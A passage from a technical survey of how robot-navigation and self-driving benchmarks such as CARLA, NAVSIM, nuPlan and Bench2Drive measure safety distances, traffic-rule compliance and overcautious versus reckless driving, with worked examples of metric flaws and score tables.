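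It also matters whether distance is measured between centres or edges. Suppose the robot is a disc of radius 0.2 metres and the person a disc of radius 0.3 metres. If their centres are 0.45 metres apart, the discs overlap by 5 centimetres, so "collision" is accurate. If their edges are 0.45 metres apart, they are not touching. Trepella and colleagues measure from edge to edge. Yao and colleagues in effect do the same, because they add both radii to their 0.25 metres. Gong and colleagues mention only the distance to the pedestrian, without saying where it is measured from.

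Changing the distance threshold can reverse a ranking. Among the seven methods that Gong and colleagues tested in crowds, the classical planner DWA spent the largest share of its time within 1.2 metres of people, 7.3%. But it had the lowest figure for entries within 0.45 metres, 10 compared with 16 for FLUX. The paper defines this figure as a count per episode but discusses it as a percentage.

### Task, speed and crowding

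No single distance limit suits every task. A robot handing somebody a parcel has to come within arm's reach, while one crossing a lobby usually doesn't. In one of Trepella and colleagues' situations, a volunteer played a curious person who blocked the robot's path while keeping about 50 centimetres away. A limit of 1.2 metres would penalise the robot for a distance that the person chose. Narrow passages also leave the robot little choice about how close it comes. When it had to turn into a passage that somebody was leaving, many of the programs spent a large share of their time in the intimate zone. The volunteers also rated the runs, and they didn't always prefer the programs that kept the largest distances.

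How dangerous a given distance is depends on speed and direction. DynBench's robot moves at up to 0.5 m/s and its pedestrians at 1.1 m/s, so a gap of 0.45 metres can close in 0.28 seconds if they approach head-on, but stays constant if they move side by side at the same speed. Braking distance also matters. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 centimetres to stop from 0.5 m/s but 1.1 metres from 1.5 m/s, so a threshold of 0.45 metres leaves ample room to stop at the lower speed but less than half the room needed at the higher one.

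The 2021 nuPlan proposal included a sensible metric that records relative speed while passing as a function of passing distance. A car that passes a cyclist 1 metre away would then get a different result at a relative speed of 2 m/s than at 15 m/s. Robot benchmarks could log both distance and relative speed for every encounter.

In a dense crowd, some intrusion is unavoidable. Yao and colleagues simulate 20 people, with an average radius of about 0.4 metres, in a square of 12 by 12 metres. If the people were scattered at random, a robot of radius 0.2 metres standing at a random free spot would be within 1.2 metres of somebody, edge to edge, roughly 70% of the time, and within 0.45 metres nearly 30% of the time. An intrusion rate of 20% might therefore be good in this crowd but terrible in a nearly empty corridor. Soualhi and colleagues also found that their robots' minimum distances and TTC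 fell as they added people. Comparing an agent with such a random baseline, or with other agents in the same crowd, is fairer than using a fixed limit.

Distance measures also can't show whether the robot or the people around it kept the distance. Yao and colleagues trained some robots among pedestrians who avoided them. These robots had a collision rate of 0.93% when tested with similar pedestrians, but 49.52% when the pedestrians ignored them, so the pedestrians in the first test were evidently doing much of the avoiding. A robot could therefore keep a safe distance among people who avoid it and still be dangerous to someone looking at a phone. Testing the same robot with both kinds of pedestrian reveals this problem, which changing the distance threshold would not.

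### Averages that hide the dangerous encounter

After choosing a distance measure, researchers usually combine results across episodes by averaging the minimum distances. Averaging can hide the most dangerous encounter. Suppose robot A's closest approach to anyone is 1.0 metre in each of ten episodes. Robot B's is 1.2 metres in nine episodes, but in the tenth it passes a child at 5 centimetres. The averages are 1.00 metre for A and 1.09 metres for B, so B looks safer.

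Close encounters barely affect the average minimum distance, as the results for FLUX show. Its average was 4.0 metres, and its figure for entries within 0.45 metres was 16. If that figure means 16% of episodes, and the average is taken over episodes, then the other 84% had an average minimum distance of about 4.7 metres or more. Even if the robot had touched somebody in every close encounter, the overall average would have fallen by at most 7 centimetres.

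The share of time a robot keeps a safe distance has a similar weakness. A robot that spends 0.3 seconds within 10 centimetres of somebody during a one-minute episode has kept its distance 99.5% of the time. If it drove more slowly and took two minutes, the share would rise to 99.75% with the same close pass.

Yao and colleagues exclude uneventful moments by averaging distances only over "danger steps", when the robot is in a place that a person is about to occupy. But this average improves if the robot adds mild intrusions to a severe one. A single danger step at 0.3 metres gives an average of 0.3 metres, and nine more at 0.5 metres raise it to 0.48 metres. The average therefore needs to be reported with the number of danger steps, which Yao and colleagues give as an intrusion rate.

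A better summary gives the number of encounters below a stated threshold and the smallest distances. In the example, robot B has one encounter in ten below 0.25 metres and robot A has none. With a few hundred encounters, researchers can also report the 1st or 5th percentile of distance. The same applies to TTC, but a single infinite TTC value also makes the average infinite. Researchers then have to cap or omit these values, and the average depends on which they choose.

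### Scoring only the successful runs

Some researchers, including Soualhi and colleagues, calculate social measures only from episodes in which the robot reached its goal. Soualhi and colleagues want to measure how comfortable the robot's behaviour is when it does arrive. They already report collisions and timeouts separately, and they argue that these would otherwise dominate the social measures without adding information. Failed episodes are also often shorter and end in a single event, which distorts minimum distance, TTC and time spent close to people.

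Measuring how close a robot comes to people in successful episodes is legitimate, but it leaves out the runs in which the robot came closest. Researchers trained a network called AttnGraph in a simulated corridor, with and without a penalty on the speed at which the robot approached people. With the penalty, the average minimum distance rose from 0.16 to 0.35 metres, but the collision rate also rose, from 27% to 37%. The 0.35-metre average covers only the 59% of episodes in which the penalised robot succeeded.

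Counting each collision as a distance of zero shows roughly how much excluding collisions affects the average minimum distance. Without any social penalty, AttnGraph averaged 0.16 metres and another network, MultiSoc, averaged 0.19, but MultiSoc collided in 38% of episodes and AttnGraph in 27%. With collisions included and the few timeouts left out, both averages fall to about 0.12 metres. In a more extreme hypothetical case, one robot succeeds in 95 of 100 runs with an average minimum distance of 0.5 metres, another succeeds in 60 with an average of 0.7 metres, and both crash into people in the remaining runs. The second robot's average is 0.2 metres higher when only successes are counted, but with crashes included the first robot's is higher, at 0.48 metres compared with 0.42.

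The successful runs are probably the easier ones. When Soualhi and colleagues limited how far and how widely the robot could see, some poor configurations had fewer successes but larger minimum distances. They suggest that the robot had met fewer people in the successful runs. Their main finding does not depend on this bias, because the reward they propose, which penalises moving into people's personal space, produced both the largest distances and the highest success rate with each network in the corridor.

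Including every run causes the opposite problem, because a robot that fails early has little chance to get close to anyone. Huang and colleagues tested a network called NoMaD on their hardest episodes. It kept at least 0.5 metres from people in 94% of steps, and its minimum distance was 1.13 metres. Human operators steering the same robot kept at least 0.5 metres away in 85% of steps, and their minimum distance was 0.52 metres. But NoMaD reached the goal in only 3% of episodes and hit walls or furniture and failed in 96%, while the humans succeeded in 80%. Trepella and colleagues, who also calculate distances from all runs, found a similar case in the narrow turn. The program with the largest average distance, 0.83 metres, failed four of its five runs because the robot stopped in the corner when the pedestrian appeared. Another program completed all five runs with an average distance of 0.52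 metres.

Benchmarks can reduce both distortions by measuring distance per encounter instead of per episode. Each time the robot and a person come within, say, 3 metres of each other, the program records the smallest distance between them, counting a collision as zero. A robot that hits a wall before meeting anyone then adds no encounters, and a crash with a pedestrian stays in the data. As with collision rates, benchmarks should report the number of encounters alongside the result.

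## Turning traffic rules into automatic checks

A car can keep a safe distance from other road users and still run a red light, so benchmarks check traffic law separately from distance. Lawmakers write traffic rules for people who already know what "stop" and "give way" mean. A program has only positions, speeds, signal states and a map, so someone has to define which combinations of these break each rule.

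### Red lights

Under the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a treaty that many countries have joined, a driver facing a red light may not pass the stop line. A program that checks this needs data on which light applies to the car's lane and where the line is. The designer also has to decide which part of the car must cross the line to count as a violation and how to treat a car that is already crossing when the light changes, since the rule specifies neither.

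CARLA lists running a red light as an infraction without defining the exact trigger. The simulator's open-source code records a violation when the rear of the car crosses the stop line of its lane while the light is red. A car 4.5 metres long takes 0.45 seconds to cross the line at 10 m/s. If the light changes from amber to red in that time, a driver who entered lawfully gets a violation. The check also misses an offence when a car stops on red with its front two metres past the line, perhaps on a pedestrian crossing, because its rear never crossed. Checking the front bumper instead would get both cases right, but would need a tolerance for a car that stops ten centimetres too far forward.

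In version 2 of NAVSIM, an agent scores 0 if it crosses a stop line on red and 1 otherwise, according to *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). This description makes no exception for turning right on red, which is legal in most of the United States after a full stop. NAVSIM's recordings come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, so a lawful turn in Las Vegas could count as a violation.

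The check also barely distinguishes between agents. Wang and colleagues list 20 results from version 2, all with traffic-light scores between 99.7 and 100. Most of the four-second scenes probably contain no red light that the agent could run, and each such scene counts as a pass. A violation rate per red light reached would be more informative. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) left this check out when they compared NAVSIM's scores with nuPlan's in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, because nuPlan's closed-loop test has no traffic-light check.

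### Stop signs, wrong-way driving and giving way

CARLA's code requires a car to slow to below 0.1 m/s near a stop sign, so a car that creeps past at 0.2 m/s fails. The code does not check whether the car also gives way, as a stop sign requires, so a car that stops for a twentieth of a second and then pulls out in front of a lorry passes the check.

For wrong-way driving, nuPlan measures how far the agent travels against the direction of traffic within one second. The agent gets full marks up to 2 metres, half marks between 2 and 6 metres, and none above 6. Because the window is always one second, these limits amount to speeds of about 7 and 22 km/h. An agent that passes a parked van at 25 km/h, spending two seconds in the oncoming lane, gets no marks, while one that crawls along that lane at 7 km/h for 15 seconds covers 29 metres and gets full marks.

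Giving way is harder to check because the offence depends on someone else's reaction. Under German law, a driver who has to give way may go only if this neither endangers nor substantially obstructs those with priority. A designer might test for substantial obstruction by failing the agent if it enters the junction and a car with priority then brakes harder than 2 m/s². This check would wrongly fail the agent when the other driver brakes for a pedestrian, and it would miss cases where the other driver swerves instead of braking.

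Such a check also needs other road users who can react. Cao and colleagues report that surrounding vehicles in version 2 of NAVSIM, unlike version 1, respond to the agent through a simple car-following model, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. A simulated pedestrian therefore doesn't react to the car, even when a real one would jump back.

CARLA has a yielding infraction only for emergency vehicles. It checks whether the emergency vehicle is ahead of the agent by the end of the scenario, so an agent can hold up an ambulance for several seconds and still pass the check. If the agent cuts off an ordinary car, CARLA records nothing unless they collide.

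### Rules that depend on what happened before

Many traffic rules depend on the order of events, such as stopping before a turn. Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer et al., 2020) translates German motorway rules into temporal logic for CommonRoad, a collection of scenes and tools for testing motion planners.

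German law requires a driver to keep enough distance, as a rule, to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. The formal rule makes an exception when another car has just cut in:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,\,t_c]}\big(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathbf{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\Big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{O}_{[0,\,t_c]}$ means "at some moment in the last $t_c$ seconds", and $\mathbf{P}$ means "at the previous time step". The symbols $\wedge$, $\neg$ and $\Rightarrow$ stand for "and", "not" and "implies". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening one step earlier. The formula therefore means that the agent must always keep a safe distance from any car ahead in the same lane, unless that car began to cut in within the last $t_c$ seconds.

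Suppose an agent is driving at 30 m/s when a car travelling at 28 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s² for both cars, the safe distance is

$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2 - 28^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 22 \text{ metres}$$

The agent is 12 metres short of the safe distance, but if $t_c$ is three seconds, it has three seconds to correct this. If it slows at 1.5 m/s², after three seconds it is travelling at 25.5 m/s and the gap is 10.8 metres. The safe distance has fallen to 4.4 metres, so the agent complies. If it keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 4 metres and the agent breaks the rule as soon as the exception ends.

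This formula does not constrain the agent during those three seconds, so the agent could even accelerate. Responsibility-sensitive safety would require it to brake. A benchmark that uses the formula should keep a separate time-to-collision check running during the exception.

### Measuring how badly an agent breaks a rule

A true-or-false check gives the same result for an agent half a metre short of the safe distance and one 18 metres short. Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous measurements, can give a degree of satisfaction, called robustness. The program computes a margin for each condition, here the gap minus the safe distance. It takes the smaller margin for "and", the larger for "or", and reverses the sign for "not". For "at every moment", it takes the smallest margin over time. In the example, the agent that slows has a margin of about +6 metres when the exception ends,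 and the agent that keeps its speed has a margin of −18 metres.

This number measures only the worst moment, so an agent that is 3 metres short for a tenth of a second gets the same −3 as one that is 3 metres short for a minute. Logging the duration as well distinguishes the two cases.

Margins are hard to compare when a rule combines measurements in different units. Suppose a stop-sign rule requires a speed below 0.1 m/s and a position within 2 metres of the line. An agent that stops completely, 1.5 metres from the line, has margins of 0.1 m/s and 0.5 metres. The program reports the smaller number, 0.1, although a speed and a distance cannot be meaningfully compared. Designers must therefore scale each margin, for example by dividing it by a typical value, and their choice affects which violations look worst. Some conditions also have no natural degree, since a light is either red or not.

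### Breaking a rule for a good reason

When a delivery van blocks the only lane in the agent's direction and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic, most human drivers would wait for a gap and cross the line. A check that applies the solid-line rule literally penalises this, but gives a full score to a car that waits behind the van for hours.

Designers can add an exception to a rule against crossing the centre line, for example allowing it when the agent's lane has been blocked for five seconds and the oncoming lane is clear. They would then have to write more exceptions, each with its own thresholds, for roadworks, fallen trees and police officers directing traffic.

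CARLA's code has a simpler solution for scenarios where an obstacle blocks the agent's lane on a two-way road. The script switches off the wrong-way check while the agent passes. This works only because the designers placed the obstacle themselves. In scenarios that could block the agent indefinitely, the simulator releases it after four minutes and records a timeout.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) proposes ranking the rules instead. Each rule scores a whole drive, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly, A does better than B on some higher-ranked rule. The table gives invented numbers for the blocked lane.

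| What the agent does | Shortfall in clearance | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until the van leaves | 0 m | 0 s | 600 s |
| Crosses in a clear gap | 0 m | 4 s | 10 s |
| Crosses in front of an oncoming car | 1.5 m | 3 s | 0 s |

If clearance ranks first, delay second and the solid line third, crossing in a clear gap is best. If the line ranks above delay, waiting is best however long it takes. Designers may also leave two rules unranked, such as delay and the line. The rulebook then gives no basis for choosing between waiting and crossing in a clear gap. This accurately reflects the designers' decision not to rank the rules, but it doesn't help a benchmark that needs a single score.

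If a strict ranking places avoiding delay above the rule against crossing a solid line, saving even one second justifies crossing. An agent could then cross the line to overtake a car doing 48 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The designers can prevent this by counting only the delay behind a stationary obstacle, but that brings back the kind of exception that ranking was supposed to avoid.

### Letting the human driver decide

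NAVSIM version 2 checks what the recorded human driver did in the same scene instead of using written exceptions or ranked rules. Its human-reference filter gives the agent full marks on any measure where the human scored 0.

Cao and colleagues introduced the filter to avoid penalising agents for errors in the data or for manoeuvres that the situation justified, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. If the map puts a lane boundary in the wrong place, the human driver will also appear to break the rule, and the filter cancels the penalty without anyone having to find the error. Wang and colleagues list the filter as applying to eight of the nine measures, including collisions and time to collision, but not to the measure of how consistent successive plans are.

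The filter does not account for how serious each violation was. Suppose the human passes the van at 25 km/h, spends two seconds in the oncoming lane and scores 0 for driving direction. An agent that enters the oncoming lane at 50 km/h and stays there for all four seconds still gets full marks. A rulebook would treat the two drives differently, because it measures how far each one breaks the rule.

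The agent can score lower when the human's violation is smaller. If the human passes the van at 20 km/h, they travel 5.6 metres the wrong way in one second and score 0.5. The filter activates only when the human scores zero, a condition that is explicit in the Autoware Foundation version. An agent that copies the human exactly therefore keeps its 0.5, but would have received 1 if both had driven 5 km/h faster.

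The clearest evidence of what kinds of failure the filter turns into passes comes from lane keeping. NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* describes the lane-keeping check as penalising driving too far from the lane's centreline for an extended time, except at intersections. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examined about 124 million lane-keeping failures that the filter had turned into passes. Of these, 64.0% still failed when the reference line was the human driver's own path instead of the centreline, and only 9.1% stayed within half a metre of the human's position throughout. Most of these paths therefore did not copy a justified human manoeuvre.

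These percentages don't measure how often the filter excuses bad driving by a trained agent. The totals imply thousands of candidate paths per scene, many of which a trained agent would never choose. Of the excused paths, 65.7% also left the drivable area, which sets the whole score to zero unless the human did the same.

On the standard test set, the human driver has no collisions for the filter to excuse, so the filter probably matters most for lanes, traffic lights and driving direction. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists version 1 results in which the human driver also has perfect scores for drivable area and time to collision.

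The filter also needs a human recording, which doesn't exist for every scene. In version 2's second stage, the agent plans again from synthetic camera images, rendered from positions near where the human was after four seconds. Wang and colleagues note that the filter does not apply there, so an agent can lose points for passing an obstacle in a synthetic scene even if the same manoeuvre goes unpenalised in a recorded one. On NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, Hong and colleagues' agent scores 98.7 for lane keeping in the first stage and 58.3 in the second. The missing filter may explain part of this drop, but the synthetic scenes can also start up to two metres to the side of the human's position, which makes lane keeping harder.

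A fairer filter would excuse the agent only up to the level of the human's violation. If the human travelled 7 metres against traffic in one second and the agent travelled 10, the program would score the agent on the extra 3 metres and give it half marks. This filter would need the underlying distances instead of the three possible scores, but the evaluator already computes those distances.

### An error that produced two sets of scores

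For a while, NAVSIM's evaluator applied the filter incorrectly. It changed the individual measures to 1 but did not update the intermediate results used to calculate the total. A scene could therefore get full marks on every measure but a total of zero. NAVSIM's changelog records a fix on 29 September 2025.

Researchers had already published scores from the old evaluator, and later papers have reported scores from both the old and new versions. Wang and colleagues mark which version produced each score and give both scores for six agents.

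| Agent | Before the fix | After the fix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| CoWorld-VLA | 86.2 | 90.0 | 3.8 |
| DriveFuture | 86.4 | 89.9 | 3.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 86.7 | 90.1 | 3.4 |
| Discrete-WAM | 87.0 | 90.4 | 3.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 88.0 | 91.7 | 3.7 |

Old scores can't be converted by adding a constant because the differences vary too much. CoWorld-VLA is behind DriveFuture before the fix and ahead of it afterwards.

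Published comparisons are also not always reliable in labelling scores as corrected or uncorrected. Hong and colleagues list 86.1 for an agent called DriveVLA-W0 and 83.6 for ReCogDrive as corrected scores, but Wang and colleagues list the same numbers as uncorrected, so for each agent at least one paper must be wrong.

In *ActWorld-JEPA*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list corrected and uncorrected scores in one column without marking which is which. DiffusionDriveV2 appears with its uncorrected 85.5 and DriveFuture with its corrected 89.9. They report that their own agent, with a corrected score of 91.6, beats Drive-JEPA's 87.8 by 3.8 points, but according to Wang and colleagues, that 87.8 is uncorrected. The fix added between 2.0 and 3.8 points for the six agents in the table, so it could account for between about half and all of this lead.

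Scores can also depend on the computer used. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* cites a user who reported in October 2024 that NAVSIM's results became normal after they switched machines. The user traced the problem to a linear-algebra function that gave different outputs for the same input. Wang and colleagues identify the exact version of the evaluator code they used, and other papers should do the same.

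### Rules that benchmarks leave out

Most driving benchmarks check only a few traffic rules, and usually only one country's version of them. CARLA and NAVSIM, for example, do not check whether the agent uses its indicators or keeps a cycle lane clear.

Recent incidents with school buses show the kind of violation such a gap can hide. In most of the United States, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, usually with an exception for oncoming traffic on a divided road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school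 year. Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 vehicles in December. Cases in Austin continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

CARLA's infractions and the measures in nuPlan and NAVSIM include no school-bus rule, so an agent that passes the bus without coming close to anyone could get full marks. NAVSIM might score it higher than an agent that stops. NAVSIM measures progress against the distance covered by a rule-based planner, which follows the lane and avoids obstacles but has no rule for school buses. If this planner drives past a bus on the other side of the road, an agent that lawfully waits loses points for progress. The filter restores those points only if the human driver scored exactly zero for progress, which is unlikely if the driver was still rolling to a stop when the scene began.

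The check would be simple to write. While the stop arm is out and the road is undivided, the agent's front must not pass the nearer end of the bus. But this rule would be wrong in Germany, where drivers in both directions may pass a school bus at walking pace when it has stopped with its hazard lights flashing. A benchmark would need to store each scene's jurisdiction and apply the rule for that jurisdiction.

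The check would also need data on whether the vehicle is a school bus and what its stop arm is doing. nuPlan's annotations put cars and buses in the same "vehicle" class. Song and colleagues built a data set for language-model drivers from nuPlan and used GPT-4.1 to add descriptions such as "a white SUV" from cropped images. Researchers could find school buses the same way, but they would still have to label the stop arm in every frame, and a four-second scene may end before the arm folds back in.

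## Telling needless risk from needless caution

A car that never moves passes almost every check described so far, because it hits nobody, keeps its distance and breaks no traffic rule. A car that never stops may also pass a test, but only by luck. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested such an agent on ten Bench2Drive routes. It ignored its sensors and steered towards the next point on the route at a constant 5 m/s. It still passed two of the ten routes and had a driving score of 48.6, within five points of two well-known camera networks, UniAD (53.4) and VAD (52.4).

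A useful test must distinguish both reckless and overcautious cars from one that goes when the way is clear and stops when it isn't. Most benchmarks penalise slowness for this purpose.

### Penalties for driving slowly

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that most agents on the first CARLA Leaderboard drove very slowly, because this made it much easier to react to other road users and carried no penalty. CARLA now penalises slow driving. Leaderboard 2.1 compares the agent's speed with that of nearby vehicles each time the agent completes a quarter of the route. An agent that falls behind can receive up to 0.4 penalty points, the number given for running a red light.

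The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, divided by one plus the total penalty points. A car that completes the route with the full penalty for driving too slowly in all four quarters, and no other penalties, scores 100/2.6, or 38. A car that completes it at the speed of traffic but hits one pedestrian gets 1.0 penalty point and scores 50, which is higher than the slow car's score even though the slow car hurt nobody.

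CARLA's time limits penalise cars that don't move. A car that never starts reaches the 180-second limit with 0% of the route completed and scores 0. In scenarios that could block the road forever, CARLA releases the car after four minutes and gives it 0.4 penalty points. A car that waits for the release and then finishes scores 71, compared with 59 for a car that rams a vehicle and finishes. As the rules are written, however, a car that stands completely still would reach the 180-second limit before it was released.

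### The same agents with and without the speed penalty

Bench2Drive leaves the speed penalty out of the driving score and reports speed separately as "efficiency". According to *BLUE*, the benchmark calculates the agent's speed as a percentage of the average speed of nearby vehicles at 20 points along the route, and efficiency is the mean of these percentages. A value above 100 means that the agent drove faster than the surrounding traffic, according to *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

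*Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives results for nine agents under both sets of rules. The paper's own network, also called Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 with the speed penalty and 73.86 without it. The table shows seven of the nine agents, from slowest to fastest.

| Agent | Efficiency | Driving score with speed penalty | Driving score without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 54 | 23.6 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
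| ThinkTwice | 69 | 39.9 | 62.4 | 22.6 |
| DriveAdapter | 70 | 42.9 | 64.2 | 21.3 |
| UniAD | 129 | 37.7 | 45.8 | 8.1 |
| VAD | 158 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 2.9 |
| Hydra-MDP | 187 | 52.8 | 60.0 | 7.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 198 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 8.0 |

Of the nine agents, the five that drove slower than traffic gained 11.8 to 23.1 points when the penalty was removed, and the four that drove faster gained 2.9 to 8.1. With the penalty, DriveAdapter scored 9.9 points below Hydra-MDP and ThinkTwice scored 12.9 points below it, but without the penalty both scored higher than Hydra-MDP. Hydra-NeXt's lead over DriveAdapter shrank from 23.0 points to 9.6. The penalty also explains why other papers report two very different scores for DriveAdapter.

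The rules differ in the speed penalty, and Bench2Drive's also allow more time. The extra time probably matters less than the speed penalty, since Hydra-NeXt's success rate rose only from 48.2% to 50.0%, and DriveAdapter's from 30.7% to 33.1%.

Authors sometimes mix up the two sets of rules. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) partly blames slow-driving penalties for the modest Bench2Drive score of SafeDrive, a cautious planner, but the score it uses comes from the version without those penalties.

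### What a speed measure misses

Efficiency has no upper limit, and researchers treat higher values as better. In Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' tests, the rule-based expert PDM-Lite has an efficiency of 251, meaning it drove two and a half times as fast as the cars around it. CARLA's list of infractions does not include speeding either. Both sets of rules therefore discourage driving too slowly, but they discourage driving too fast only through the crashes it causes.

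The efficiency score also reflects little of the time a car spends standing still. The program measures speed at points along the route, so a car can wait for a minute between two points without lowering its score if it then drives off briskly. UniAD stood still 46% of the time yet had an efficiency of 135.

Among the eight agents that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, faster ones had higher driving scores (correlation 0.85). They attribute this to agents that stall or crawl and so leave routes unfinished. A given agent would not necessarily improve by driving faster. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner from the same team that first works out which speeds are safe and then picks one. When it picked the fastest safe speed instead of the middle one, its efficiency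 rose from 176 to 253, but its driving score fell from 74.3 to 69.5 and its success rate from 49% to 40%.

On another set of 48 routes, SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score (94.6) and the lowest efficiency (92) of nine agents. On the 220 standard routes its efficiency was 212, so efficiency figures from different sets of routes aren't comparable.

Bench2Drive's comfort score, by contrast, favours agents that stand still. Across the eight agents, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. This is partly because a stopped car passes every comfort check and partly because programming errors made moving cars fail. For example, the program compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates look 57 times too large. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length instead of one-second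 pieces. Time spent stopped then added nothing to the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

Even a perfect speed measure could not show whether a particular stop was right, since stopping in front of a closed road and stopping in front of an open one give the same reading. The test also has to include information on whether the car could have got through.

### Changing one thing at a time

Bulat and colleagues build their tests around this question. They take one scene and vary a single measured factor, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars. They label each variant as passable or blocked before testing any agent, and then run each agent with three traffic seeds per variant. From the runs they estimate two probabilities at each width:

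- **Commitment** is the probability that the agent attempts the passage.
- **Competence** is the probability that it passes without contact.

Where commitment is higher than competence, the agent is trying gaps it can't reliably manage. It is being needlessly cautious if its commitment is low at gaps a car could use. Bulat and colleagues call the pair of curves a failure-boundary profile.

To summarise a curve, they fit

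$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x^*)}}$$

where $x$ is the width, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve and $x^*$ is the boundary, the width at which the probability reaches one half. If an agent fails at every width up to some point and succeeds at every width beyond it, there is no gradual curve to fit, so they take the midpoint. The expert, for example, refused at 3.02 metres and passed at 3.26, which gives a boundary of 3.14. They treat repeated runs as separate draws and resample them to get an interval for each boundary.

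### Driving through a closed corridor

In the main example, a car is parked on each side of the road, and the gap between them narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to zero. The four narrowest gaps are below the 2.30-metre limit for the agent's 1.84-metre-wide car and count as blocked, which gives 12 blocked runs per agent. TFv6 is a newer relative of TransFuser++ that uses a camera, a laser scanner and radar. BridgeDrive is another learned planner.

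| Agent | Attempts gaps from | Passes cleanly from | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (PDM-Lite) | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | any width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | any width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

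SimLingo drove on in every blocked run, touched the parked cars every time, and had the highest driving score. BridgeDrive also drove on every time but averaged 36.1, below the three agents that always stopped, which averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. So the driving score doesn't consistently reward forcing a way through, and it doesn't separate agents that do so from agents that stop.

An agent that forces its way through a closed corridor can outscore one that stops, probably because of how the score combines route completion with collision penalties. The agent that stops has covered roughly 40% of the route and scores about 40. The agent that forces its way through can cover the whole route, but under the older CARLA penalties that Renz and colleagues list for Bench2Drive, each vehicle it hits multiplies its score by 0.6. It therefore outscores the stopped agent after one collision, with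 60 points, but falls slightly below it after two, with 36. In one pair of runs with the corridor fully closed and the same seed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive pushed through and scored 54.5.

The boundaries also show caution that can't be seen in the stop counts. The expert does not attempt gaps narrower than about 3.14 metres, although HiP-AD gets through 2.51 metres without contact at least half the time. This excess caution gives the expert a driving score of 69.9 on the passable widths, the lowest of all the agents. HiP-AD takes too much risk between about 2.19 and 2.51 metres, where it usually attempts the gap and usually touches something.

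### Scoring the decision

Bulat and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake in a measure called decision accuracy:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{goes and passes cleanly} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stops} \mid \text{blocked}]\Big)$$

An agent that always stops has a decision accuracy of 0.5, because it is right about every blocked variant and wrong about every passable one. An agent that always goes scores at most 0.5, and less if it touches anything on the passable variants. Only an agent that can tell blocked variants from passable ones scores higher. TFv6, for instance, stopped in all 12 blocked runs between the parked cars and refused 8 of the 24 passable ones. If it passed cleanly in the other 16, its decision accuracy there is ½(16/24 + 1), or 0.83.

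Bulat and colleagues count a run as a miss if the agent hesitates until the scenario's time limit has expired and then passes. They leave out any run in which the agent gets through a "blocked" gap without contact.

The overall figure is an average over three scenes: the parked cars and two versions of a left turn across oncoming traffic. In the left turns, either the speed of the oncoming cars or the spacing between them varies, and each gap in the traffic is labelled as one the agent should use or one it should let pass. Each agent met 29 gaps that it should let pass.

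| Agent | Average driving score | Decision accuracy (95% interval) | Waited, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (PDM-Lite) | 79.8 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 13 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) | 6 |
| PlanT 2.0, best of three trained versions | 72.6 | 0.56 (0.50–0.61) | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 (0.39–0.49) | 0 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 (0.19–0.36) | 0 |
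| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 3 |

BridgeDrive has one of the better driving scores but the worst decision accuracy. It passed cleanly in only 21 of the 40 runs where it should have gone, and almost never stopped when it should have. The intervals for TFv6 and PlanT 2.0 overlap, so their order is uncertain.

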